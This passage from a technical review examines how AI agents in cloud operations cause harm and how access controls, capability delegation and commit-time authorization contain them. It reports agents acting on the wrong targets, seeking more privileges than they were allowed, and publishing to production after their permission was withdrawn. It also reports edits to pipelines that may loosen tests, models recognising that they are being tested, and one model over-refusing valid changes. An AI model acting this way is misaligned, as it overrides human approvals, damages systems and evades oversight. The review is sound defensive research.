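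Agents hit the wrong target far more often when the instruction was vague. Among runs in which the agent acted, 9.6% hit a wrong target when the instruction named one exact object, and 75.1% did when it used a phrase like "the old one" that fitted several objects. Agents acted almost as often when a mistake could do more damage. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the instruction placed the task on a contained system and 64.0% when it placed it on a shared or production one. The rates may be lower for the strongest current models, because two of the three tested (Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4) were small. The overall rates also depend on the share of ambiguous instructions, and Ji and colleagues deliberately made many of them ambiguous.

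Needless repair is the least studied error. Among the 13 benchmarks that Fu and colleagues compare, only ORCA-bench fully includes cases where the right response is to change nothing. It has 195 such cases, but its agents write reports on recorded data and cannot repair anything. There is therefore little data on how often agents would try to repair a healthy live system.

### Many faults at once

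The benchmark *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, September 2026) gives indirect evidence. In most tests, the agent handles one incident at a time and is told that something is wrong. *SRE-Marathon* instead injected about 60 faults into a running application over an hour, at a quickening pace, and continued monitoring for another half hour. On average, around six faults were active at once. Every two minutes, the agent received the full history of alarms and had 110 seconds to investigate and act. The benchmark removed each fault after four to twelve minutes.

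Tian and colleagues compared ten methods, nine of which used a language model (Kimi K2.5 or the low-cost GPT-5.6 Luna). The tenth, Runbook, used a fixed table that matched each alarm to a restart, a rollback or extra capacity. Runbook repaired 2.4% of faults while they were active, more than any other method.

The table shows the actions seven of the methods took with Kimi K2.5 (Runbook used no model) in one run on each of three applications. An action counts as hitting a live fault if it touched the service where an active fault had started.

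| Method | How it works | Actions | Hit no live fault | Reached a fault later repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runbook | Fixed table, no model | 179 | Under half | 4 |
| Keep-agent | Rules group the alarms, a model plans repairs | 69 | 46% | 2 |
| RAG | A model reads retrieved logs and writes one plan | 68 | 47% | 0 |
| ReAct | A model alternates reasoning and tool use | 46 | About 4% | 0 |
| OpenSRE | Open-source operations agent | 30 | About 7% | 0 |
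| OpsMem | Diagnosis method with a memory of past cases | 5 | Not stated | 0 |
| ORBIT | Keeps its own notes and task list between rounds | 0 | None | 0 |

The paper reports that 44 of ReAct's 46 actions and 28 of OpenSRE's 30 reached faults that were never repaired. The remaining two actions by each agent give the figures of 4% and 7%. The paper shows the totals for Codex, Claude Code and a diagnosis method called COCA only in a chart, without giving the numbers. Two of COCA's actions reached a fault that was later repaired, and none of Codex's or Claude Code's did. With GPT-5.6 Luna, three of Keep-agent's actions and two of Codex's reached a fault that was later repaired.

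ReAct and OpenSRE usually found the right service but applied a remedy that did not work. In one run, Claude Code correctly identified a service with a bad software version, which needed a rollback. It first tried two configuration changes that did not help and a patch that the benchmark's safety rules rejected. It then tried the rollback two minutes before the fault was due to end, which was too late for it to take effect.

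Nearly half of the actions by Keep-agent and RAG touched no service with a live fault, but not all of these were needless. A few repaired a fault through a neighbouring service, and others may have come after the fault had ended. Keep-agent leaves every incident open for the whole run, so it can act on a fault that the benchmark has already removed. The equivalent in production would be restarting a service that had already recovered.

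SRE-Marathon's headline score reflects little of this. For each fault, an agent earns a third of a point for linking the fault to its alarms, another third for then locating its cause, and the last third for then repairing it. The benchmark averages these points over all faults, multiplies the average by 100, and halves the result if the agent attempts a forbidden operation. Keep-agent came first with 41.3. ORBIT scored 25.6 without taking any action, about the same as ReAct, which took 46 actions.

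Tian and colleagues also tried to measure harm to users by comparing the number of failed or slow requests in each agent's runs with the number in a run where nobody intervened. With Kimi K2.5, RAG's runs had 50% more and Codex's had 32% more. With GPT-5.6 Luna, both agents' runs had fewer. The measure is noisy, though. ORBIT's runs had 7% fewer even though it took no action, and OpsMem's had 24% more after only five actions in three runs. The 50% increase for RAG suggests that its repairs hurt users, but one comparison run per application is too few to establish this.

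The tiny repair rates are partly due to time pressure. When faults stayed in place until the end of the run, ReAct repaired 50% of faults in runs with five and 18% in runs with ten, compared with 0.6% in the marathon. The shorter runs also differed from the marathon in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of load. Stronger models might also do better, and Tian and colleagues say they deliberately chose cheap ones.

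### Agents' changes to pipelines

The evidence on pipelines comes from real projects, but it covers agents' coding work in general rather than fault repair. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) examined 8,031 agent pull requests that changed files in YAML, the format most pipelines use for their configuration. YAML files accounted for 3.25% of the file changes, and only a third of those, about 1.1% of the total, were CI/CD configuration. The paper's abstract, however, gives 3.25% as the share for CI/CD configuration itself. In the wider dataset, about 7% of agent pull requests (2,383 of 33,580) touched CI/CD configuration.

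Maintainers merged 67.8% of the agents' pull requests that changed CI/CD configuration and 71.8% of the others. GitHub's Copilot was an exception, with 58.7% of its pull requests merged when they changed the configuration and 40.9% when they did not. Pipeline runs succeeded about equally often with configuration changes (75.6%) and without them (74.9%). Ghaleb concludes that agents' configuration changes are as reliable as their ordinary code.

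The build figures only weakly support that conclusion, because a pull request that edits the pipeline can also change the tests it must pass. Deleting a failing test, for example, can make a build pass. Ghaleb does not report how many of the changes loosened a check, and acknowledges that merge and build rates may not fully capture correctness. Merge rates are somewhat better evidence because a person could have noticed a loosened check before merging.

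Shah, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of AI Bots Footprints in GitHub Actions CI/CD Workflows*, counted 61,837 pipeline runs triggered by agents' pull requests in 2,355 repositories. Their figures imply that about 80% of the runs succeeded. The paper's introduction attributes all of the runs to 3,067 pull requests, but its methods section shows that this number covers only pull requests with failed runs. Bug fixes made up the largest group of failures, at 17.6%, while changes to CI/CD made up 3.4%. Projects with more agent pull requests tended to have lower success rates, but the correlation is weak (−0.34) and may arise because busy projects run more demanding tests.

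The two studies rank the agents' reliability differently, even though both start from the same public dataset, AIDev. Codex has the highest success rate in Shah and colleagues' figures (94%) but the lowest in Ghaleb's (64%). Shah and colleagues counted only runs that the agent itself had started and that ended in success or failure, which left 180 runs for Codex and 37 for Claude. Ghaleb counted all completed runs on the agents' pull requests, including cancelled ones. Neither ranking is a sound basis for choosing an agent today, because the data come mostly from 2025 and newer models have replaced those that produced the pull requests.

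A failed run before a merge is often a good result because the pipeline has caught a problem. A bad change that passes is more harmful, but neither study tracks merged changes in production to look for such errors.

### What injected faults leave out

Injecting faults lets researchers compare agents fairly, but they cannot use the results to predict how often an agent will do harm at a particular company, because they choose which faults to inject and how many. Tian and colleagues say that their schedule of faults does not reproduce a typical hour in production. The same agents would score differently if the faults were easier or rarer.

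An injected fault also has a known cause and usually a known fix, whereas engineers may never agree on the cause of a real incident. Some injected faults only imitate the symptoms of a defect, for instance by dropping network traffic. Clark and colleagues object to tools that do this because the only true remedy is to switch off the tool. They count 6 such scenarios among the 36 in ITBench, and Qi and colleagues used the same tool, Chaos Mesh, for their 302 incidents.

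Test systems also hold no data that anyone would miss, and colleagues don't change them while an agent waits for approval, for example by moving a database onto a disk. The benchmarks can therefore reveal an agent that picks the wrong target, but they provide little evidence about withdrawn approvals or rival agents. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Fu and colleagues cite earlier work in which Gemini 2.5 Pro could often tell it was being tested, and they wrote their instructions to avoid revealing the test. Several of the applications are public, so models may have seen their code in training.

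*CloudIR-Bench* (2026) uses reports of real cloud incidents instead of artificial faults. Models must predict the cause and remedy from a written summary, with no system to repair or damage.

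## How much access should the agent have?

An agent should have only the access its current task needs, and only until the task is done. Security engineers have recommended this rule, called least privilege, since the 1970s. It limits the harm from a wrong choice, because an agent whose credentials cover only one resource cannot delete another. Few organisations follow it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's finding that accounts across several clouds used only 1% of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed.

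### How access becomes excessive

The simplest way to give an agent access is to give it the permissions of the person using it, as AWS did with Kiro. An engineer's permissions have to cover everything that person may need to do over months, so most of them are irrelevant to any one task. An agent may use permissions that the engineer would ignore during that task. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes agents as typically having the same access to every tool, whether or not the task calls for it.

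A token can be just as broad. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a user asking a coding assistant to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository. The task needs two read-only tools. If the user signs in with an older type of GitHub token with the "repo" scope, the assistant gets about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and they work in any repository the user can access. GitHub also offers read-only tokens limited to one repository. But the user's next request might be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and a token that covers both tasks avoids an interruption. The PocketOS token was too broad in the same way.

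The PocketOS agent found that token in an unrelated file, so an agent's real access includes any credential it can reach. According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), many agent frameworks guide developers to store keys unencrypted in environment variables, settings that a program normally passes to every program it starts. An agent with command-line access can often print these keys.

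An agent's access can also grow while it works, because it may hand a subtask to another agent that has its own credentials or create a resource that comes with credentials. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, point out that the same authorised request for a cloud machine can return one with a read-only role for the task or one attached to a much broader identity. In the second case, an agent with no right to delete volumes might delete them by running the delete command on its new machine.

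Broad access is riskier because some agents often use more of it than a task needs. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios, in which six chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) explores two remedies, instructing the model to prefer the least powerful tool and training it further to use more powerful tools only as a last resort. Either might make misuse rarer, but the agent would still have more access than it needs.

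### Capabilities that can only shrink

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) defines a capability as a resource, an operation, a set of constraints on the action, and a lifetime. In the V-17 example, the engineer might pass work to an operations agent, which passes the deletion to a clean-up agent.

| Holder | Resource | Operations | Constraint | Ends |
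|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Every volume | Read, create, delete | None | 18:00 |
| Operations agent | Test volumes | Read, delete | At most five deletions | 12:00 |
| Clean-up agent | V-17 | Delete | One deletion | 10:15 |

If the clean-up agent mistakenly gives the identifier V-71, the system refuses the request because it falls outside the agent's capability. If the agent is still working through its queue at 10:20, the capability has expired and the agent has to ask again. A limit on tools alone would not catch the wrong identifier, because the agent is using the right tool. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends limiting the arguments of each request, the data that comes back and the access that a sub-agent receives, as well as the tools.

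Each holder of access may pass on all or part of it, but never more. Suppose the operations agent, which is restricted to test volumes, could give a helper the right to delete any volume. It could then delete a production volume through the helper, whether deliberately or through a single mistaken instruction.

In Tallam's notation, Kᵢ is the set of capabilities at step i of the chain, and every delegation must satisfy Kᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Kᵢ. The system removes expired capabilities and then checks an action against the intersection of all the sets, K* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ. If an agent has broad access left over from another job, that access counts only if everyone earlier in the chain had it too. The subset sign has to be read loosely, because a capability that ends at 10:15 is not literally a member of a set whose capabilities end at 12:00. Capabilities have to be compared part by part, and the delegated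 one can't have a wider resource, an extra operation, a looser constraint or a later end.

Tallam built the policy checker for such a system and ran it on 5,000 random delegation chains. The checker computed the right intersection every time and rejected all 5,000 attempts to pass on a capability that the delegator lacked. Each check took 5 to 15 microseconds on average, which is negligible compared with a model's response time. Tallam simulated the agent and the systems around it, so the test supports the checker's logic but does not show that a company could route every action through such a check.

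### Credentials for a single decision

A capability doesn't limit an agent that also holds an ordinary role with broad permissions, because the agent can then call the cloud's API directly. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) therefore gives the credentials to a separate program, the broker, so that the agent never receives one it could reuse. In the paper's example, an agent proposes to open port 443 in a firewall to one range of internal addresses. A policy service checks the proposal and signs a certificate for that change. The broker verifies the certificate, obtains a short-lived credential that can only open the port in that firewall, makes the change and records the result.

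The design works only if the cloud refuses changes from every other identity an agent could use. One forgotten key with write access, such as the PocketOS token, would let an agent bypass the broker. The broker, which He and Yu assume is secure, also becomes an attractive target. Where a cloud's permissions are too coarse to express a limit, the broker must enforce it another way or refuse the change.

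He and Yu built a prototype of the broker for AWS and Kubernetes. In *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026), they also tested a related system on 10,000 synthetic changes in a simulated cloud. Several automatic evaluators judge each proposal, and a broker then issues a credential that typically lasts five minutes for a destructive action. Each approval left an average of 450 resources open to change with standing roles, compared with one when a credential was issued for each decision. In 300 trials, they tried to use an approved credential for a different action or resource, or after it had expired, and the broker rejected every attempt. The whole decision took 58 milliseconds on average.

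The fall from 450 to one proves little by itself, because the design allows one resource per credential and He and Yu chose how broad to make the standing roles. Their further trial, which kept the evaluators but went back to standing roles, is more informative. All 300 attempts would have succeeded, so careful approval did not contain the agent while broad credentials remained in use.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) moves the access decision earlier, to when the agent receives its task. Companies have traditionally granted access by role because nobody could adjust a person's permissions for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can compute permissions from it, and the paper concludes that this is feasible. The paper correctly argues that nobody can misuse a credential the system never issued, but task-based scoping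 doesn't protect other credentials the agent can reach. Task descriptions can also be ambiguous, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns, and a manipulated request may produce broader permissions than the user intended.

### Separate agents for reading and writing

Diagnosis consists mostly of queries, so an agent can do much of its work without write access. *AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among four agents. An Observer plans but never interacts with the system. A Probe runs read-only commands, and an Executor makes changes using commands from an approved list. A Compressor condenses their output for the Observer.

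The researchers ran AOI on 86 AIOpsLab tasks with the small model Qwen3-14B. It solved 38.6% of them on average over five runs, compared with 22.1% for Stratus using the same model. The researchers credit the separation of reading from writing, but AOI also has its own methods for memory and compression, so the comparison does not show how much the separation contributed. Only 13 of the tasks were repairs, and AOI's lead on those (23.1% against 15.4%) amounts to one task. The scores also do not measure whether the agents avoided damage.

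*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter arrangement that had been in production at Microsoft for eight months. More than 20 agents help run a network spanning hundreds of data centres. They can read from the core platform and, through an intermediary, from network devices, but they cannot write to either. When an agent identifies a repair, it calls a playbook, which is a fixed script that engineers have reviewed and tested. The playbook has the write permission. An agent can do only what the permissions of the person it acts for, its own limits and the circumstances all allow. For example, a limit might allow an operation only during an active incident and on at most ten devices.

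Malik and colleagues report no unauthorised writes and 47 blocked attempts to gain extra privileges in 1,474 playbook runs. Agents regularly tried to use tools they were not permitted to use, sometimes because they hallucinated capabilities. Most refusals were because of the arguments in a request.

This is better evidence than a simulation, though it comes from the system's builders and has no comparison group. "No unauthorised writes" means the access rules held, but it does not count authorised playbook runs that were mistakes. The rules also let agents write to corporate and DevOps systems, and if those include code repositories or pipelines, a write there could still reach production.

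*Zero Trust for Agentic Pipelines That Touch Cloud Production* (Patel, 2026) recommends a similar division, with separate identities for agents that observe, advise and operate. The operating agents would get short-lived credentials that work only on named projects and resource types, and only during approved hours. Patel writes as a practising engineer and offers no test results.

### Resources that the agent creates

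None of these limits restricts what a newly created resource may do. Zhu and Wang describe a task that allows spending twenty dollars on one isolated, read-only machine. The price, payment and delivery are all correct, but the machine comes with an administrator's credential.

Their remedy is to quarantine each new resource so that the agent cannot use it. The system checks with the provider what the resource can actually do, and releases it only if those powers fit the task. The check covers everything the agent has acquired so far. Otherwise, an agent limited to one worker machine could enrol four free ones under four account names, each acceptable by itself. A refund restores the agent's allowance only if the provider has also destroyed the credential.

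Cloud providers offer part of this protection. AWS, for example, has one permission for launching a machine and another for attaching a role to it. Zhu and Wang want a check that works the same way across providers and types of resource. In their 60 main test cases, the system accepted all 20 legitimate acquisitions and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. They also ran 18 cases on a local machine using Docker, a program that runs software in isolated containers. Both legitimate cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe ones caused an unauthorised start. They have not tried the design on a live cloud, and they wrote the test cases themselves.

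### A layered design for Kubernetes

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, October 2026) presents a reference architecture for Kubernetes that combines several of these limits. The architecture is designed for an agent that an attacker already controls, so every limit has to hold whatever the model outputs.

The agent runs inside the cluster, but network rules let it reach only the model, a gateway and the service that looks up network names. It has no route to the API server, the component that accepts changes to the cluster. To act, it sends a request to the gateway, which identifies the agent and the person behind it. The gateway then checks both the tool and its arguments, because the same command that adds copies of a service can shut it down by setting the number of copies to zero. If the request passes, the gateway forwards it to a tool server, which holds the credentials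 and calls the API server.

The API server then checks the request again, a step that Kubernetes calls admission control. The sample rules stop agents from deleting workloads, scaling them to zero, or altering the parts of the cluster that hold Kubernetes' own components or the agents. These rules deliberately repeat some of the gateway's checks, so the API server can still reject a harmful request if someone misconfigures the gateway or the agent steals a token and bypasses the gateway.

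A company would have to extend the sample before relying on it. The sample applies only to accounts in the agents' section of the cluster, but the tool servers that send the requests have accounts elsewhere. According to the paper's list of components, the rules should cover both. The sample also covers only two types of workload, so the tool server's own permissions would have to prevent the deletion of a storage volume.

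The architecture also limits how many changes an agent may make in a given time. A "circuit breaker" hands the incident to a person after repeated failed repairs to the same object, repeated refusals, or a change that does not improve the original alarm. These limits are meant to stop an agent from repeatedly restarting a service when the real fault is in a database the service depends on. Podala Narasimha considers such loops the most likely harm in practice because they can happen without an attacker.

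The paper suggests no figures for the budgets, which are hard to set. In SREGym, Stratus made about twice as many repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis as after a right one, so a tight budget would stop many misguided repairs but also some that were about to work. A budget also can't stop a single destructive change, such as the one request that deleted PocketOS's database.

The architecture as a whole is still a proposal, although most of its components, including admission control, are established products or features. Podala Narasimha works through four scenarios on paper and supplies sample configurations, but reports no measurements. Nobody has yet shown how well the combination contains an agent or how many useful repairs it blocks.

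### When an emergency needs wider access

Narrow access rights can block a repair when delay does the most harm, as AWS's list of supported actions did in Takayama's test. In Microsoft's deployment, an agent can act only while the person it represents has an active session, which Malik and colleagues acknowledge can cause problems with incidents outside working hours.

The usual response is to grant wider rights on request, for a short time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that extra access require explicit authorisation instead of coming from broad permissions set at deployment. Microsoft's system grants rights to change configurations for up to eight hours, but an agent can use them only through a playbook. In the simulation in *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, all 2,000 emergency requests went through with credentials limited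 to one target, typically for two minutes, but the designers had anticipated those emergencies.

Parkinson and colleagues propose a more flexible scheme. An agent starts with a small baseline of access and can request more, up to a limit its owner sets. Each extra right is a lease that expires after a set time. Every minute the agent holds a lease uses up part of a budget, which refills over time. Reading might have a weight of 1, writing 3, and changing settings or permissions 9. The rate also rises with repeated requests and as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination of rights. Because the agent can see these rates, it can choose a method that uses less of the budget or give a right back early. When the budget runs out, access returns to the baseline and the owner receives one combined request.

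Nobody has tested this scheme, and it seems poorly suited to a long outage. An agent that kept asking for access would face rising prices and might lose its rights halfway through a repair, while the owner was asleep. The owner also has to set the outer limit in advance, so it may exclude a repair that an unforeseen fault requires. And if people grant nearly every request, temporary rights restrict the agent little more than broad rights would. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts.

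The drawbacks of narrow rights are hard to judge because few studies measure them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that researchers should count wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. Malik and colleagues report that their system wrongly refused 0.3% of operations, but that figure may miss repairs that no agent attempted because nobody had written a playbook for them. For the rarest emergencies, He and Yu do not change the agent's rights and instead rely on people with separate emergency credentials.

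### A permitted action on the wrong state

Suppose the queue had been shorter and the clean-up agent had sent its command to delete V-17 at 10:14. The command would have arrived a minute before the capability expired and passed every scope check, because this was the one deletion the capability allowed. But a colleague had started keeping a database on V-17 at 10:12, and the command would have destroyed it. A narrower capability would not have helped, because the agent would have been acting within its permission.

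Podala Narasimha accepts this limit, noting that a policy can forbid arguments known to be harmful but cannot determine whether a permitted restart is wise. He and Yu likewise concede that if their evaluators use outdated information, the system may issue a narrow credential for the wrong action. The engineer could add a constraint that allows the deletion only while nobody is using V-17, but that depends on the volume's current state, which can change between the check and the deletion.

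## How can an approval stop matching the change that runs?

An approval can become invalid before the agent acts on it if the person who gave it withdraws it, it expires, or the facts it was based on change. An approval can also fail to cover the change from the start, as when a person approves one command and the program runs another. These two failures need different checks. Confirming that the approval is still valid will catch a withdrawal but not a mismatch, because a mismatched approval can still be valid for a different change.

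### An approval withdrawn at 10:10

Suppose the cloud provider keeps a version number for each volume and raises it whenever somebody changes the volume. V-17 is at version 12 when an engineer approves its deletion at 10:00. At 10:10 the engineer withdraws the approval in the company's approval system. Nobody changes the volume, so it is still at version 12 at 10:20, when the agent sends a delete command with a condition that the provider should refuse if the version is higher than 12. The credential is valid and the version matches, so the provider deletes V-17 and reports success. It does not check the approval system, where the withdrawal is recorded.

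Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, tested this with a ticket-tracking service and a separate approval service. After an agent prepared a change to a ticket at version 7, the approval service revoked the approval, but the ticket stayed the same. A check on the ticket's version let the change through in all 15 runs. Rereading the approval before sending the change stopped the change every time. But when the approval was revoked just after the rereading, the change again went through in all 15 runs.

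Pipelines had a similar fault before agents were common. Administrators of Jenkins, a widely used pipeline server, can approve the script that defines a build and later revoke that approval. Jenkins (2024) disclosed that anyone with permission to run builds could repeat an earlier build whose script had since lost its approval, or restart it partway through. The fault did not affect scripts that had never been approved. The corrected versions block repeats of builds whose scripts have lost approval.

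The 10:15 expiry time on the clean-up agent's access would stop the deletion at 10:20, but a deletion at 10:14 would still succeed, four minutes after the engineer withdrew consent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* adds that a permission can last longer than its task or expire partway through it. People who are asked to renew permissions too often tire of it and choose a broad "remember my approval" option.

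How long an approval should last also varies by system. *Approved Too Late* (2026) examined five simulated systems that adjust themselves as conditions change, and compared the verdict on each proposed adjustment with the verdict it would get after a delay. With the same delay setting in all five, between 5.3% and 48.4% of verdicts changed, depending on the system. An approval lifetime short enough for the least stable system would force many needless renewals in the most stable one.

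An approval can become outdated, even if nobody withdraws it, when another session changes the resource after the approval. In *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026), a program that checked only for revocation passed every cancellation test but failed every test in which another session had changed the resource.

An approval can become outdated when the agent's authority changes, even if the approval and its target stay the same. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) describes a trading agent that gets authority for an order, which then waits in a queue. While it waits, new evidence leads the system to lower the agent's trading limit and raise a counter, the authority epoch, from 41 to 42. The gateway refuses the order because it carries the number 41. The same mechanism could stop a repair if a company replaced the agent's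 model while the repair was waiting. Shajari has tested the design only with a simulated broker.

### Approvals that never covered the change

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security advisories for vulnerabilities, all since fixed, in three agent products: Cursor, Claude Code and the open-source agent OpenClaw. In five of them, an approval stayed in effect after the facts it depended on changed. In the other 12, nothing changed between approval and execution, but the product did something the approval did not cover.

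One of the five involved the command "sh ./script.sh", which runs the commands in a file. According to GitLab's *OpenClaw's system.run approvals did not bind mutable script operands* (2026), the approval covered the command but not the contents of the file. Someone could get approval, rewrite the file, and have OpenClaw run the new contents. In another case, an approved action in OpenClaw's queue still ran after the operator's policy became stricter.

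The 12 mismatches are more varied, as these four examples show.

| Product | What the person approved | What ran |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | The command on the screen | The command with extra, hidden arguments |
| OpenClaw | One exact command, with "Allow Always" | The same program with other arguments |
| OpenClaw | A run on one machine | The run on a different machine |
| Claude Code | A plug-in at one fixed version | The latest code on a branch with a matching name |

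Approval dialogs can also misdescribe an action, so that a person agrees to something other than what the agent will do.

The vendors classed four of the five stale approvals, but none of the 12 mismatches, as time-of-check to time-of-use errors, which supports dividing the failures into these two kinds. The collection can't show how common either kind is, because 13 of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw and Santos-Grueiro counted only cases that a vendor had published and fixed.

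Each fix checks a single fact, such as the script's contents or the machine's name. Popular toolkits for building agents also have incomplete checks. LangChain and OpenHands don't recheck the approval policy or the target's state before running an action that a person has approved. OpenAI's toolkit ties the approval to a specific call and a fingerprint of its arguments. This protects against a swapped command, but doesn't detect whether someone has started using a volume since the approval.

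### One complete justification at the moment of writing

Santos-Grueiro's remedy, called commit-time authorization, moves the decision to the commit point, the last moment at which the system can still refuse the change. The system allows the change only if it has at least one complete and current justification. This can have up to five parts, which for V-17 might be:

- A live grant: nobody has withdrawn the engineer's approval, and it has not expired.
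- Current premises: the facts behind the approval still hold, such as that nobody is using V-17.
- Ready dependencies: whatever had to happen first has happened, such as a backup.
- An exact binding: the approval is for deleting V-17, and so is the request.
- An eligible path: the run that sends the command still has the job, and nobody has cancelled it.

The company's policy sets out which parts a given change needs. Every policy must require a grant and a binding.

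All the parts must belong to the same justification. Santos-Grueiro shows why with an example of two approvals for one ticket that is now at version 8.

| | Status of the approval | Ticket version it relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Live | 7 (outdated) |
| Approval 4 | Withdrawn | 8 (current) |

A system that checks the parts separately can take the live grant from approval 3 and the current version from approval 4. Each part passes, but no approval in force covers changing the ticket at version 8. CommitGate, the program that implements the scheme, prevents this by giving all parts of a justification a common identifier and refusing sets whose identifiers differ. When Santos-Grueiro switched off that check in a test, the mixed approval went through. The problem has appeared only in constructed cases so far, and none of the 17 advisories involves it.

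Keeping every justification on record also protects legitimate changes. If two engineers have each approved deleting V-17 and one withdraws their approval, the other's is still enough. A system that stored only the first approval would block the deletion if the first engineer withdrew it.

CommitGate checks each request twice. It first authenticates the parts of the justification, looks up their current status and compares them with the proposed change. The engineer might withdraw the approval after this check, so the service that holds the data repeats it in the same indivisible step as the write. This leaves no time for a withdrawal between the second check and the write. Santos-Grueiro used the proof checker Lean to prove that, under this arrangement, no change can take effect unless its justification is valid at that moment. The first check took at most 0.63 milliseconds longer, on average,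 than a simpler one that used the same evidence.

### How agents respond when their authority changes

Such mechanisms would matter less if agents noticed on their own that an approval no longer held. Santos-Grueiro tested five models on 18 tasks that involved making lasting changes to local services. The instructions allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. After the agent started work, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval or altered another fact that the change depended on. The agent got either no signal, a factual notice, or a tool for checking the current status.

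The table shows in how many runs the agent completed the task by making a change it no longer had authority to make. The services in these runs had no protection of their own.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Used the tool after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
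| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |

Fable has fewer runs because Anthropic's cybersecurity filter refused the others.

The figures without a signal are high partly because of how the test was designed. In 22 of the 36 cases, the agent could not discover the change, so completing the task necessarily counted against it. The other 14 cases are more informative because the agent could have found the change by rereading the records. GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in 8 of them, Sonnet in 9 and Gemma in 13.

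A notice almost solved the problem for the three strongest models, but only because it reached them in time. Qwen failed 15 times with a notice, 12 of them because it sent the write together with the preparation, before any notice could arrive. The status tool helped GPT, which nearly always used it, but helped the others much less. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may check more often. However, a model that always checks can still lose its approval right after the check.

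Models can also be too cautious. In a more artificial test, each model learned whether its authority was still valid and then had to commit or abort, with no chance to check again. Qwen committed 207 of 215 invalid changes. GPT committed only 4 of the invalid changes, but it also aborted all 54 valid changes.

Santos-Grueiro repeated the experiment with software releases. Agents running on OpenHands had to fix old bugs in Requests, a popular Python library, then test and publish the fixes. After an agent had read its permission to publish to production, the release service withdrew that permission without telling it. Under its instructions, an agent that lost this permission should publish to staging, for which it had separate approval.

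GPT, Fable and Sonnet each made four attempts under each set of conditions. When the release service checked only that the code repository was in the expected state, the agents published to production without permission in all 12 attempts. When it also checked the permission in the same step as the publication, they never published to production. They published to staging instead in 11 attempts and stopped in one. No agent had checked the permission's status before first trying production, so the service's refusal, rather than the agent's caution, kept the release out. Qwen and Gemma seldom got as far as publishing, so their runs provide little evidence.

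All the unauthorised releases passed the code's tests. The scoring in τ-bench, a well-known benchmark for customer service agents, also misses revoked permissions. Santos-Grueiro added a revocable permission to three of the benchmark's retail tasks and revoked it just before the agent's first change. Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet made the change anyway in every run, and the scorer gave full credit because it compares only the final state of the database. A success rate therefore can't show whether an agent still had permission.

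An agent's own changes can make an approval stale. In another test, all five models asked for two changes to the same ticket at once, and a reviewer approved both at version 7. The first change raised the version to 8, so the approval of the second no longer matched. In all five cases, LangChain applied the second change and the protected version rejected it.

The strict policy in that test tied each approval to the version of the whole ticket, so a change to a field the agent had never read was enough to void the approval. Such changes caused three or four refusals per model. Agents often recovered by rereading the ticket and asking for fresh approval, but each new request takes up a person's time.

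### Approving the result of a command

Even when an approval is current and names the exact command that runs, it may not cover everything the command does. In the PocketOS incident, one request to delete a volume also deleted its backups. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore ties the approval to the permitted result.

In the researchers' example, an application approves changing invoice 4711 from pending to paid. A database trigger, a rule that runs automatically when certain data change, also adds a notification that nobody approved. The command reports success, and anyone who looks up the invoice will find it marked paid. The researchers' system, EffectMatch, would catch the extra notification.

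1. Before the command runs, the application lists the permitted changes, in this case one change to one invoice.
2. EffectMatch ties that list to the current state of the task and to a single execution. If the company blocklists the vendor in the meantime, the approval lapses.
3. It marks the approval as used before the command can have any effect, so that a retry or a crash cannot use it again.
4. It runs the command inside a transaction, a group of changes that the database can still cancel, and records every change.
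5. It compares the record with the list. If they match, the changes become permanent. If not, EffectMatch cancels them all and blocks any later work that depends on them.

In the paper's notation, A is the collection of approved changes and E is the collection of changes the execution produced. If the record of E is complete, the outcome is exact when E = A and diverged when E ≠ A. If EffectMatch can't establish that the record is complete, the outcome is indeterminate. Both collections count repeats, so two identical payments do not match an approval for one.

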